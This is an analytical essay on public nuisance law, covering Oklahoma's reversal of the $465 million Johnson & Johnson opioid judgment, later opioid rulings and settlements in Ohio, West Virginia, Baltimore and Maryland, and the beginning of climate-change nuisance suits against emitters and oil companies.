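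After hearing 33 days of evidence, Judge Thad Balkman found that J&J had told doctors they were undertreating pain and had taught them about "pseudoaddiction". According to this idea, a patient who kept asking for higher doses or came back early for more was probably still in pain rather than addicted, and the doctor should prescribe more opioids. Oklahoma doctors testified that they had relied on misleading information from the company and would not prescribe the same way today. Legal Newsline pointed out that the state did not call anyone who had become addicted to J&J's own products. A failure-to-warn suit could hardly have gone ahead without such a person.

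Judge Thad Balkman ruled for the state on 26 August 2019. According to Dieker's *You'll Pay for What You've Done*, he saw nothing in Oklahoma's nuisance statute that required a connection to property. He also held that the First Amendment did not protect J&J's marketing. He called the opioid crisis a "temporary public nuisance that can be abated", in remarks quoted in NonDoc's *Read the full Johnson & Johnson opioid ruling by Judge Thad Balkman*. He ordered J&J to pay $572,102,028 for one year of an abatement plan.

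Balkman had mistakenly put the cost of developing a programme for babies born dependent on opioids at more than $107 million instead of $107,683. He acknowledged the error, according to Courthouse News' *Oklahoma Judge Lowers Opioid Damages by $107 Million* (2019). His final judgment in November reduced the award to $465 million. He refused to give J&J credit for the $355 million that Purdue and Teva had already agreed to pay.

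Balkman also refused to make J&J pay for a second year of the plan. The state's witnesses had said it would need at least 20 years to work, but he found too little evidence of what the later years would cost. Both sides appealed. The state wanted J&J to pay for 20 years, or about $9.3 billion, and the Oklahoma Attorney General argued that nuisance law requires a liable company to fix the whole problem.

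### Why the majority reversed

On 9 November 2021 the justices reversed the judgment five to one; three of the court's nine members did not take part. Miller (2021), in *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson*, reported that nuisance claims were then central to about 3,000 suits against drug makers, distributors and pharmacies.

Justice Winchester's majority opinion in the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Mike Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) starts with the history of the state's nuisance statute. The legislature enacted it in 1910 to codify the common law and has amended it only once, to exempt some existing farms. Over the following century, the majority wrote, Oklahoma's courts had recognised two kinds of public nuisance: crimes, and activities that physically damaged property or made it unfit to live in. A footnote lists examples,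 including a leaking oil pipeline, quarry dust, an overgrown hedge, forty cats in one home and betting on dog races. The court had considered nuisance claims over the sale of goods only when the sale or marketing was illegal. The majority presumed that the legislature knew of this reading of the statute and had accepted it.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The footnote shows which kinds of claims Oklahomans had brought, but the statute may allow others. None of the listed cases rejected a claim that someone had lied to sell a lawful product, so the legislature had no such ruling to accept.

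The majority next held that the state had not shown interference with a public right. Like Rhode Island's Supreme Court in 2008, it limited public rights to shared resources, so it considered the harm opioids had done to thousands of people to be private injuries. When the state argued that the public has a right to health, the majority replied that nuisances such as sewage and diseased animals have no beneficial use, whereas opioids treat pain. It also adopted an argument from an Illinois handgun case that a public right to be safe from the misuse of lawful products would make every brewer and bar liable for drunk driving.

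Balkman found that J&J advised doctors to give more opioids to patients who showed signs of addiction, so a doctor who did this was following the company's advice, not misusing its product. The comparison with brewers does not fit this finding, because brewers do not advise bartenders to serve more alcohol to customers who show signs of addiction. The usefulness of opioids does not settle the matter either. A leak from an oil pipeline is a nuisance even though pipelines are useful, and the state was complaining about J&J's false advice rather than the painkillers.

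The majority next reasoned that after J&J sold a drug, it could not control how wholesalers distributed it, how doctors prescribed it or how patients used it. J&J had even less control over the 97% of opioids that other companies sold, yet Balkman had made it pay for the harm from those as well. The majority added that J&J could not abate the nuisance, because it had stopped promoting opioids years before and addiction would continue even if it paid for the whole plan.

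The majority was right to worry about the 97% of prescription opioids in Oklahoma that other companies sold. If J&J had paid in proportion to its sales, its share of the $465 million would have been about $14 million. That might have been too low, because some of its marketing was unbranded and could have helped sell other companies' opioids. J&J's small share of sales affects how much it should pay, but it does not show that J&J owed nothing for the effects of its own marketing, which it controlled.

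The majority also objected that manufacturers could be liable forever. People in Oklahoma usually have two years to sue for negligence or over a defective product, but those deadlines don't apply to nuisance claims, and Balkman's judgment covered drugs sold more than 20 years earlier. The objection is more convincing for lead paint, which can poison a child 80 years after someone put it on a wall, than for J&J's opioids. J&J still owned the American business for one of them in 2015, two years before the state sued.

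Finally, the majority thought that Balkman had taken over the legislature's job by dividing the money among 21 government programmes. About half was for addiction treatment, and $103 million was for preventing pain and treating it without opioids. About $11 million was for extra staff at state bodies, including the dental and veterinary boards and the attorney general's own office. The court had never let the state collect money for a judge to divide up in this way, and the majority said that elected officials were better placed to weigh the competing interests. It also worried that businesses could not tell what the law required of them, and that if J&J was liable, sugar producers might be liable for obesity and car makers for lung disease.

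The objection to the spending plan is a good one. California's lead paint fund paid mainly to make particular homes safe, while much of Oklahoma's plan was ordinary health and policing policy, such as extra staff for a veterinary board. But a court could answer the objection by ordering a narrower plan, without ruling out the whole claim.

### A warning claim in disguise?

The majority classified the case as a product liability matter before it discussed public rights or control. It reasoned that the state's main complaint was that J&J knew, or should have known, about the dangers of opioid abuse and addiction and failed to warn of them in its marketing. The majority wrote that public nuisance and product liability have "boundaries that are not intended to overlap". It quoted the Third Restatement's comment against nuisance suits over products, and a treatise stating that failing to warn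 of a product's dangers does not create a nuisance claim. Courts have rarely been so blunt in saying that public nuisance cannot replace warning law.

This argument works only if the state's complaint was about missing warnings, and only part of it was. By the majority's own account, the state also said that J&J had exaggerated the benefits of opioids and played down the dangers. A doctor who had read an accurate warning about addiction might still have prescribed more if J&J had persuaded her that apparent signs of addiction were really signs of untreated pain. J&J needed to stop giving that advice, because adding a sentence to the label would not have solved the problem. The majority mentioned Balkman's finding that the marketing was false but did not discuss what the company had told doctors.

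In the majority's favour, misleading someone about a danger is often hard to separate from failing to warn them of it, as when paint companies recommended white lead for playrooms. According to Dieker, J&J's answer to the suit included two defences from warning law: that its duty was to inform doctors rather than patients, and that the users were sophisticated. But if the wrong was lying, the obvious alternative to public nuisance was fraud, not product liability. Oklahoma had sued for fraud and then dropped the claim.

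The argument also assumes that product liability law offers a remedy for the harm. It offers one to injured patients, and the majority cited a 1974 case in which Oklahoma's court recognised a duty to warn a patient or his parents that a polio vaccine could cause polio. But the state was seeking the cost of dealing with an epidemic, and the majority did not say that the attorney general could have recovered that cost through a product liability claim. Patients could sue separately, but each would have to prove that J&J's drug, rather than one of the many others on the market, caused the injury. Oklahoma's presumption that people heed warnings would not help them prove this.

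Even if the same wrong fits both claims, the majority had a practical reason to allow only product liability. If states could avoid that law's deadlines, causation rules and defences by suing for nuisance, those limits would be useless in the largest cases. In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, Beck (2022) welcomes the decision and compares such suits to forcing a square peg into a round hole. The concern about avoiding product liability's limits is a serious policy argument, but it does not follow from the definition of either claim.

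### Justice Edmondson's dissent

Justice James Edmondson of the Oklahoma Supreme Court dissented. He thought the state had a valid claim but that Balkman's judgment was wrong.

He started with the statute's requirement of an unlawful act or a neglected duty, which applies to each of the four effects listed in section 1. The clause on health does not mention property. The court had already defined the wrongful conduct required for a private nuisance as "unreasonable, unwarranted, or unlawful" use of property, so in his view a nuisance did not have to be a crime.

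Edmondson also used this reading to answer the fear of unlimited liability. The majority had quoted a federal appeals court's warning, from a case about asbestos plaster in North Dakota schools, that nuisance could become "a monster" that devours the rest of tort law. Edmondson replied that the federal court had ignored the statute's requirement of wrongful conduct. On his view, a sugar producer that sold its product honestly would face little risk of liability under the statute, but J&J could be liable because it had made false statements about safety.

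Edmondson then gave examples of public nuisances that had nothing to do with the defendant's land, such as a wagon left in the street. In 1908 a New York court held that a jury could treat a fireworks display on Madison Avenue as a public nuisance, even though the city had no specific rule against it and the plaintiff was suing over a personal injury. Selling diseased or adulterated food was another old example, and he thought it similar to selling opioids with false information about how to use them safely. William Sheppard's list from the 1660s supports him on this point.

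Edmondson replied to the warning argument that the majority had confused a type of claim with the conduct that proves it. Historically, a person who tripped over a log someone had left in a road could sue either for nuisance or through an "action on the case", the ancestor of negligence. Oklahoma had abolished the old rules that tied each wrong to a particular form of lawsuit, and its courts let people choose between overlapping remedies unless the legislature has made one exclusive, which it had not done for product liability. This seems to me the better account of how nuisance and product liability relate, although it leaves open whether allowing both claims is wise.

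Edmondson agreed with the majority that the $465 million judgment could not stand. Because J&J had stopped its marketing, he saw the case as one for damages rather than abatement, so a jury should hear it. He also objected that Balkman had relied on conduct outside Oklahoma and had not linked the cost of treating addiction to the drugs that J&J wrongfully marketed in the state. Edmondson would have sent the case back and based damages on J&J's market share during the years of deceptive marketing.

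That solution also has problems. An Oklahoma statute limits each wrongdoer to its own share of the damages, but it exempts suits brought by the state. Edmondson quoted the exemption and relied instead on general principles of fairness and an 1879 New York case about polluted streams. The majority also thought that a government could seek only abatement, not damages. Justice Kuehn, who joined the majority, went further and wrote that public nuisance in Oklahoma is not a tort and will not become one unless the legislature changes the nuisance statute.

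### How much depends on Oklahoma law

The argument from the statute's history is the part of the decision most specific to Oklahoma, because it depends on a 1910 law and on the cases that the state's courts later happened to hear. It could still apply in North and South Dakota, which have nearly identical statutes and where trial courts had already dismissed similar opioid claims.

In other states, a broad nuisance statute has not determined whether courts allow claims like Oklahoma's. The ABA Journal called Oklahoma's law unusual because it does not require interference with property, but Dieker lists 15 other states with similarly broad statutes, including California, Florida and New Jersey. California's courts allowed a nuisance claim over the marketing of lead paint, while New Jersey's rejected one. The Oklahoma majority took its narrow idea of a public right from the common law and from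 courts in other states, not from the wording of the state's statute.

The majority's other reasons could apply to almost any product. Most manufacturers lose control of their goods when they sell them, though the argument about lack of control would be much weaker against a company that kept running its product while people used it. The objection to perpetual liability applies to anything that lasts a long time, and the objection to judges funding public programmes applies to any large abatement plan.

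The warning argument is the broadest, because a lawyer can describe nearly any suit over a dangerous product as a complaint about what its maker failed to disclose. It also puts governments in a difficult position, because in California they had to prove that the companies knew of the danger, but in Oklahoma alleging such knowledge helped turn the case into a product liability claim.

Other courts were more divided than the majority suggested when it described a "clear national trend" towards limiting public nuisance to the use of land or property. Beck acknowledges that most federal trial judges who had considered opioid nuisance claims let them proceed, and that state trial judges generally did too. Those rulings did not mean that the governments would win.

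The decision still allows some nuisance claims in Oklahoma. The majority accepted that a crime can be a public nuisance, and it stressed that opioids were lawful products but did not consider whether J&J's deceptive marketing was itself a crime. A state that could prove criminal marketing might therefore still have a claim under the majority's rule. The decision also allows claims over property damage. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, revived a public nuisance claim by a cattle ranch that accused Valero of letting a pipeline leak. The factory owner with the leaking solvent tank could still face a nuisance suit in Oklahoma, but the company that made the tank probably could not.

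## Opioid claims in other courts: verdicts, reversals and settlements

Oklahoma had sued companies that made opioids. Other governments also sued the distributors that shipped the pills to pharmacies and the chains that sold them to patients. These cases concerned the same epidemic and often the same companies, but judges and juries reached conflicting results. As of December 2026, none of the governments in the table below has a nuisance judgment that has survived an appeal. Drug companies have still agreed to pay tens of billions of dollars to settle similar claims.

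| Plaintiff | Defendants | Who decided | Result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three California counties and Oakland | Four makers | State judge, 2021 | Nothing: no proof that marketing led to inappropriate prescriptions | Overtaken by the makers' settlements |
| Lake and Trumbull Counties, Ohio | Three pharmacy chains | Federal jury, 2021; federal judge, 2022 | $650.6 million for abatement | Vacated in 2025 because a state statute bars the claim |
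| San Francisco | Walgreens, a pharmacy chain | Federal judge, 2022 | Liable for failing to check suspicious prescriptions | Settled for about $230 million in 2023 |
| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia | Three distributors | Federal judge, 2022 and 2026 | Nothing: no proof of unreasonable conduct | Plaintiffs plan a second appeal |
| Baltimore | Two distributors | Jury, 2024; state judge, 2025 | $266.3 million in damages, cut to $51.8 million; $100.5 million for abatement | Vacated in 2026 |
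| Anne Arundel County, Maryland | Pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers | Maryland Supreme Court, 2026 | No claim: no public right affected | Binding on Maryland's courts |

### Control further down the supply chain

In November 2021 Judge Peter Wilson of the Orange County Superior Court ruled for the opioid makers Johnson & Johnson, Teva, Endo and Allergan after a trial without a jury, although a California appeal court had already upheld liability for knowingly promoting lead paint. The governments suing them had argued that misleading marketing increased opioid prescriptions and that overdoses rose with them. Wilson held that harm from medically appropriate prescriptions is not an actionable nuisance, and that the governments had not shown that the marketing produced inappropriate ones. Some of the extra opioid prescriptions helped people in pain, whereas every extra tin of lead paint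 used in a nursery added to the hazard, so the lead paint plaintiffs did not have this problem.

In August 2022, federal judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco held Walgreens liable under California's nuisance law. He found that its pharmacies had filled large numbers of suspicious prescriptions without investigating them, and that the company had not given its pharmacists enough time to do so. San Francisco did not have to show that advertising had influenced doctors, because the wrong was in how the pharmacies filled prescriptions. Walgreens settled before any appeals court reviewed the finding.

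Pharmacies and distributors were easier targets than makers because they had more control over where particular pills went. A distributor receives each order from a named pharmacy and can refuse to ship it, and the federal Controlled Substances Act requires it to watch for suspicious orders. A pharmacist can see the prescription, the prescriber's name and often the customer. Justice Booth (2026) explained in *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland* that a Maryland pharmacist who has reason to believe that a prescription serves no legitimate medical purpose must check with the prescriber. If the suspicion remains, the pharmacist must refuse to fill the prescription and report the matter to the prescriber's licensing board.

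These powers largely answer the Oklahoma court's objection about control, but they would not satisfy Rhode Island's stricter rule, because the pills have left the pharmacy by the time they do harm. The legal duties give a court an existing standard for deciding whether a company behaved unreasonably.

The argument that defendants had control is weaker against pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), which run prescription plans for insurers and never handle the drugs. Anne Arundel County alleged that PBMs took rebates from opioid makers in return for giving opioids preferred status and few limits on their lists of covered drugs. That gave them influence over demand, much as marketing did for the makers.

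In the two main state supreme court rulings on claims against these later defendants, Ohio's court relied on a statute and Maryland's relied mainly on the idea of a public right. Neither court based its decision on control.

### Ohio's statute abolishing the claim

Lake and Trumbull Counties, outside Cleveland, sued CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. A federal jury found the chains liable in November 2021, and Judge Dan Polster ordered them to pay $650.6 million in August 2022. The companies appealed, arguing that the Ohio Product Liability Act had abolished the claim.

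The Act abolishes all common law product liability claims, leaving only those it allows. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), Ohio's legislature added a paragraph in 2006 stating that a product liability claim "also includes" any common law public nuisance claim alleging that a product unreasonably interferes with a public right. The paragraph covers interference through a product's design, manufacture, supply, marketing, distribution, promotion, advertising, labelling or sale. The counties argued that the new words only gave an example of a claim that already met the older definition, which would let a suit for abatement survive if it fell outside that definition. The pharmacies replied that the new words widened the definition to include every nuisance claim over a product.

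The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Supreme Court of Ohio to decide, and its question specifically covered suits for abatement, whether through orders or payments. On 10 December 2024, the Ohio court adopted the pharmacies' reading in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024). The justices were largely unanimous, according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal of $650 million opioid*. The Sixth Circuit vacated the judgment against the pharmacies in January 2025.

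The Ohio ruling resembles Oklahoma's but has a firmer basis, because the Ohio court applied a boundary between nuisance and product liability that the legislature had written, while Oklahoma's majority drew that boundary itself. The Ohio court decided only that the counties could not bring this kind of claim. It did not clear the pharmacies of wrongdoing, and the jury had found that they contributed to a nuisance.

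Counties can still sue under the Act, as Court News Ohio's summary explains, but this is unlikely to help them much. The Act's ordinary claims compensate for death, injury and property damage, and a county that wants money for addiction treatment has suffered none of these itself. Suing a different defendant would not have helped the counties either, because the Act covers makers, distributors and sellers.

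### Two rulings by one judge in West Virginia

Huntington and the surrounding Cabell County had received 81 million pills over eight years, according to Newsday. They sued the country's three largest drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson. The *Order Certifying Question* (2024) records their allegation that the companies kept shipping quantities they knew, or should have known, were larger than any legitimate market could use. They sought $2.6 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*.

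Judge David Faber heard the case without a jury in 2021 and ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover selling and distributing products. Otherwise, he wrote, people could sue over "any product with a known risk of harm" (quoted in My Buckhannon's *Drug distributors win landmark opioid case brought by West Virginia local governments*). He also found that doctors' good-faith decisions had determined how many pills arrived. Douglas reported that he thought the only remedy against liable distributors would be to make them stop distributing the drugs.

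The governments appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. It had to apply West Virginia law, so it asked the state's highest court whether distributing opioids could be a public nuisance. The state court declined to answer in May 2025 because the facts were still in dispute and any answer would have been advisory, according to Dechert. By that summer, federal judges in West Virginia disagreed sharply about the theory, according to Law360's *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al*.

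The appeals court therefore had to predict how West Virginia's court would rule. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), a Fourth Circuit panel vacated Faber's judgment. It held that distributing too many opioids may be a public nuisance under West Virginia law, as the law blog Regulatory Oversight (2025) summarised. The panel also thought Faber had not properly examined whether the distributors' conduct let pharmacy orders avoid being flagged as suspicious. On the remedy, Judge Barbara Keenan asked how anyone could abate widespread public harm "without some cost incurred or money spent", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Opioid Distributors Can’t Shake $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025).

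This was the most favourable appeal ruling that any of these governments obtained, but it binds federal courts only when they apply West Virginia nuisance law. The state's highest court could still disagree with the prediction.

In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again, in a 243-page decision. He found that the governments had not proved unreasonable conduct, so he no longer needed to say that nuisance law excluded products. He wrote that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" explained the volume (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). Distributors received bulk orders and did not see individual prescriptions. He asked how filling those orders could be unreasonable when pharmacists needed them for prescriptions that doctors had written in good faith.

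That reasoning is strong against a claim based only on volume, but less convincing about the duty the appeals court had emphasised. A distributor must judge an order by what it can see, such as a sudden jump in size, and an order can look suspicious even if the prescriptions behind it later prove genuine. But the plaintiffs also had to show that investigating such orders would have kept some pills from being misused. If nearly all the prescriptions were genuine, few orders would have been stopped, and the distributors' failure to check would have caused little harm. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Farrell, said they would appeal.

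### Pricing an abatement fund in Baltimore

A Baltimore jury heard a similar case against McKesson and AmerisourceBergen in the autumn of 2024 and found both liable. It awarded the city $266,310,333 for past and future costs. Judge Lawrence Fletcher-Hill then had to decide whether that sum was excessive and how much the companies should also pay for abatement. The Circuit Court for Baltimore City's *Memorandum Opinion on Abatement Remedy* (2025) shows how a court can calculate what defendants owe for an epidemic.

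He started with the companies' share of the blame. The jury had made them responsible for 97% of the harm, which Fletcher-Hill thought no reasonable reading of the evidence could support. He made four reductions, each applied to what remained after the one before:

- He removed 26.4%, because at least that proportion of the misused prescription opioids had come from good-faith prescribing, for which the distributors were not liable.
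- He removed 10% for sales unconnected with the distributors' unreasonable conduct.
- He removed another 10% for the part played by sellers of heroin and illegal fentanyl, but only from 2014 onwards.
- He kept one third of what was left, because pharmacies and illegal sellers of prescription opioids were also to blame.

Multiplying the remaining fractions gives 0.736 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.333, or about 19.85%. The actual share was slightly higher, at 19.92%, because the deduction for heroin and fentanyl did not apply to the first three years. The judge gave the city a choice between $51.8 million in damages and a new trial on the amount.

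The first reduction is hard to reconcile with Faber's findings. Both judges were dealing with McKesson and AmerisourceBergen during the same epidemic. Faber attributed the volume of opioids to good-faith prescribing, while Fletcher-Hill allowed the jury to attribute almost three-quarters of the misused pills to something else. The judges were not measuring quite the same thing, since a pill prescribed in good faith can later be stolen or sold. Even so, the contrary results came partly from different views of the facts as well as the law.

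The next step was to decide what abatement would cost. The city's expert, Susan Sherman, had designed a 15-year plan that included overdose medicine, addiction treatment, public education and help for children. Another expert estimated its full cost at $9.05 billion. After deductions and an adjustment to present value (the amount needed today to cover future payments), the city asked for $5.26 billion.

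Fletcher-Hill accepted Sherman's general view that removing barriers would bring more people into treatment, but he did not trust her forecast that the plan would raise the share of addicted residents in treatment at any one time from 13% to 41.7%. He doubted the starting figure, which may have missed many patients whose doctors prescribed their treatment in ordinary offices. The target was simply Maryland's current average, and another expert had adjusted his model until it reached that figure. The judge wrote that "the posited result is producing the model". He also criticised the city for deliberately not checking which services already existed.

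He therefore built a smaller plan from parts of the city's. He set its length at ten years because the companies' unreasonable conduct had ended by about 2020 and its effects were fading. He kept programmes that could connect drug users with treatment, such as drop-in centres, mobile vans and teams that respond to overdoses. He left out job training, food support and HIV prevention as too remote from the distributors' wrongdoing, although he accepted that HIV prevention had undeniable health benefits.

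Fletcher-Hill also left out addiction treatment, the most expensive item. In an ordinary injury suit, the *collateral source rule* stops a defendant from paying less because someone else, such as an insurer, is already covering the cost. Courts in Florida and New Mexico had applied the rule in opioid cases, but Polster had refused to in Ohio, and Fletcher-Hill agreed with him. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, already paid for most treatment in Baltimore, and Fletcher-Hill wanted the distributors' money to pay for services that nobody else was funding. That makes sense if the only aim is to reduce addiction, but it leaves taxpayers paying a cost that wrongdoers helped to create. He acknowledged that in a simpler case, such as a landslide across a road, a court might charge the defendant the full cost even if a public body would normally do the work.

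Finally, he applied the deductions and divided the total.

| Step | The city's proposal | The judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the plan | 15 years | 10 years |
| Programmes | The whole plan, costing $9.05 billion | Selected programmes, without addiction treatment |
| Overlap with the damages | Subtract $25.5 million over five years | Subtract a quarter of the city's yearly amounts |
| Share of addiction that began with misuse of prescription opioids | About 81% on average | The same yearly percentages |
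| The two distributors' share of the blame | 97% | 19.92% |
| Present value | $5.26 billion | $100.5 million |
| Division between McKesson and AmerisourceBergen | 70 to 27, as the jury had found | 70 to 27: $72.6 million and $28.0 million |

Judging by the final figure, the programmes he selected cost about a tenth as much as the city's plan, so his choice of programmes reduced the bill even more than his view of the companies' share of the blame. The division of blame still made a large difference. Under the approach in California's lead paint case, where each company was responsible for the whole cost, the same programmes would have cost the distributors about $505 million.

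One of the best objections to Oklahoma's judgment was that it had made J&J pay for harm from other companies' opioids. A judge can avoid this problem by making a defendant pay only for its own share of the harm and leaving the rest to others. In Baltimore, other companies had already settled, and Judge Fletcher-Hill let the city combine their money with the abatement payment.

The judge based the 10% deductions and the final third on his own judgment of the evidence, not on measurements. If he had kept half instead of a third in the last step, the abatement payment would have risen to about $150 million. He chose each figure in the city's favour because the rules for reducing a jury's award required him to find the largest sum the evidence could justify. He then used the same share for abatement, where no such rule applied.

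### Maryland's highest court rejects the claim

The city accepted the reduced damages in August 2025, which left it with a total award of about $152 million against the two distributors. It lost that judgment eight months later.

The federal judge hearing Anne Arundel County's suit against pharmacies and PBMs asked Maryland's highest court whether licensed dispensing of a controlled drug, or running a benefit plan for it, could be a public nuisance. On 23 March 2026 Booth, writing for the majority, answered no. She rejected the companies' argument that public nuisance must involve property, because Maryland's cases contain no such limit. She also rejected the county's claim that Maryland had adopted the Second Restatement's broad definition. She wrote that Maryland officials had used public nuisance to prosecute offenders or obtain court orders, and that the court had never let a government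 recover damages for it.

The county's main problem was that Booth refused to recognise a public right to be free from the effects of people diverting, misusing or abusing a lawful product. Like Oklahoma's majority, she feared that recognising such a right would leave liability without a limit, and she gave fast-food restaurants as an example. The county had cited the apothecaries on William Sheppard's list from the 1660s. She answered that opioids, unlike those apothecaries' goods, are fit for human consumption, because they help many patients when doctors prescribe them correctly.

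That is a good answer for a correctly filled prescription, but the county alleged that the companies had ignored evidence of misuse and diversion and used their data to increase sales. A pharmacist who fills a prescription despite good reason to think it illegitimate breaks the Maryland rules that Booth described. The question put to the court referred only to "licensed dispensing", which made the conduct sound more innocent than the county alleged.

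Booth added that she would have refused to expand nuisance law even if the county had shown a public right, because federal and state rules already regulate opioids so closely. Those rules gave pharmacies the duties and control that made them attractive defendants, but they also gave the court a reason to leave the problem to regulators. The penalties in those rules are small compared with the cost of an epidemic. Maryland's pharmacy board can fine a pharmacy up to $10,000 and a distributor that knowingly breaks the rules up to $500,000, and neither fine would pay for much of Baltimore's plan.

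Her stronger argument was about fair warning. Maryland judges had repeatedly stopped officials from declaring something a nuisance without a clear standard. In a 1985 case about a concrete plant, an appeal court complained that under the county's code, "a nuisance is essentially what the board says it is". A statute can provide a clear standard, and Maryland's legislature had recently passed two such statutes. A 2024 law makes certain conduct by gun companies a public nuisance. Another, passed after a bridge in Baltimore collapsed, covers transport companies that damage public infrastructure and force it to close. Both let governments recover compensation. Ohio's legislature had used the same power to abolish nuisance claims over products.

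Justice Shirley Watts disagreed with the part about public rights. She thought it inconsistent for the majority to decide that question while saying it was leaving the matter to the legislature. Andre Davis, a former federal judge and former Baltimore city solicitor, told The Daily Record (2026) that nuisance claims might still be possible after careful analysis of each case. But in April the court vacated Baltimore's judgment and sent the case back in light of the Anne Arundel ruling, according to the Miami Herald. Baltimore's case involved distributors instead of pharmacies, and a jury had found that the distributors acted unreasonably. The court's brief order did not discuss either difference.

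### What the settlements prove

Most governments' cases never reached a verdict. In 2021 the three big distributors and J&J agreed to pay up to $26 billion to resolve thousands of suits, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The distributors were to pay about $21 billion of this. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed in 2022 to pay a combined total of nearly $14 billion, and Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, later agreed to pay about $7 billion through Purdue's bankruptcy. According to Newsday, all the national deals together could total more than $50 billion.

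The companies paid this money before any final appeal ruling had endorsed the claim, so the settlements are weak evidence on whether the claim was legally sound. They do show that the companies took seriously the risk of losing. A company that faces a $2.6 billion claim and expects a 10% chance of defeat has reason to pay up to $260 million to end it, before counting its lawyers' fees. The suits also included other claims, such as fraud, so nobody can tell how much of the money the companies paid to avoid a nuisance verdict.

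In West Virginia, for example, shortly after Faber first ruled for the distributors, they agreed to pay $400 million to the state's other cities and counties, according to a lawyer for Cabell County quoted by Douglas. The federal ruling did not bind the state judge who was about to try those claims, so the companies could still have lost. Huntington and Cabell County had stayed out of the national settlement to seek more money at trial. They got no share of the $400 million, and so far they have won nothing from the three distributors in court.

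Baltimore did better by holding out, but mainly because other companies settled with it. In August 2025 WMAR 2 News reported that the city had won $579.8 million in all. About $427 million of that came from settlements, which the city keeps even though it lost the judgment. Settlements also help keep the law uncertain, because they can end a case before an appeals court rules on it, as happened after San Francisco's victory over Walgreens. That uncertainty gives both sides a reason to bargain.

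Four months after Maryland's highest court rejected the nuisance claim in the Anne Arundel decision, seven drug companies agreed to pay the state $13 million and accept safeguards on their future conduct (Hayward 2026, *Seven drug companies to pay Maryland $13M in opioid settlement*). The ruling did not affect claims under other laws, so the settlement is weak evidence that nuisance still gave the state bargaining power. Pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) are still fighting, and in October 2026 they won an order blocking hundreds of additional cases that a judge had allowed against them, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Blocks 100s Of Opioid MDL Cases Targeting PBMs*.

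The 2021 agreements require states and local governments to spend at least 85% of the money on dealing with the opioid epidemic. That includes treatment, prevention and much else, so officials have far more choice than Fletcher-Hill's list of programmes gave them. The agreements require public reports only on money spent for other purposes, so it is hard to tell how much has gone to programmes that work. Fletcher-Hill would have made Baltimore report to him in detail on its abatement money every four months for two years and every six months after that, and show that it was not using the money to replace its ordinary spending. Those conditions ended when the judgment was vacated.

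## Climate change: public nuisance claims against emitters and fossil fuel companies

Maryland's highest court rejected Anne Arundel County's climate change claim the day after it rejected the county's opioid claim. The opioid companies had at least helped supply pills that people in the county took, but greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere. The warming that raises the sea along Maryland's coast therefore comes from emissions in every country, and nearly everyone alive has contributed to them. Governments first brought nuisance suits against companies for emitting these gases. After federal courts rejected those suits, governments sued oil companies under state law for deceiving the public about what burning their fuel would do.

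### Suits over emissions

Federal judges rarely make common law, but they have long done so for pollution that crosses state lines. Georgia relied on this federal common law when it won its case against the Tennessee copper companies in 1907. In 1972 the US Supreme Court confirmed that it also covered Illinois's public nuisance claim over Milwaukee's sewage in Lake Michigan, but warned that Congress might one day replace it with legislation. Congress passed the Clean Water Act within months. When the case returned in 1981, the Court held that, because of the Act, judges could no longer set stricter limits under federal common law.

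Lawyers call this *displacement*, where a federal statute overrides federal judge-made law, as distinct from *preemption*, where it overrides state law. Displacement is easier to establish because federal judges make common law only where Congress has left a gap, whereas courts usually presume that Congress did not intend to override state law.

In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together emitted about 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 2.5% of all human emissions. They wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). It held that the Clean Air Act had displaced the claim by giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, whether or not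 the agency had used that authority. Setting a limit requires weighing environmental benefit against the country's need for energy, and the Court thought an expert agency was better equipped than a judge to do this.

The Alaskan village of Kivalina sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies to make them pay for its relocation, rather than to cap their emissions. About 400 people lived in the village, on a narrow barrier island that was eroding as the sea ice protecting it disappeared. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Kivalina v. ExxonMobil* that the Clean Air Act displaced claims for damages as well as abatement. The village had also accused some of the companies of conspiring to mislead the public about global warming, but that claim depended on the nuisance claim and failed with it.

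The result was harsher for Kivalina than for the states in the power company case. The EPA could in principle give the states the lower emissions they wanted, but limiting power plant emissions would not give Kivalina the money to move its village. Neither court decided whether the companies had caused any harm. The Supreme Court also left open whether the Clean Air Act preempted state-law claims, and governments brought those next.

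### From emissions to deception

New York City sued five oil companies in 2018 under New York's nuisance and trespass law. It accused them of playing down the dangers of climate change, but its claims mainly concerned their production and sale of fossil fuels. In *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), the Second Circuit federal appeals court ruled for the companies. It held first that federal common law had always governed interstate pollution because state law could not, and second that the Clean Air Act had displaced that federal common law. Finally, it held that state law did not then "snap back" into effect, because only Congress could give the states authority they had never had.

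The Clean Air Act doesn't regulate emissions in other countries, so the court rejected that part of the claim on a separate ground, that creating a federal remedy would interfere with foreign policy.

On this reasoning, a body of judge-made law that no longer offers any remedy still prevents state law from applying. The court conceded that the cases on this point were "not a model of clarity". The reasoning also assumes that the suit is about pollution. If the suit is about something else, such as lying to customers, the reasoning fails at its first step because federal common law never governed such a suit.

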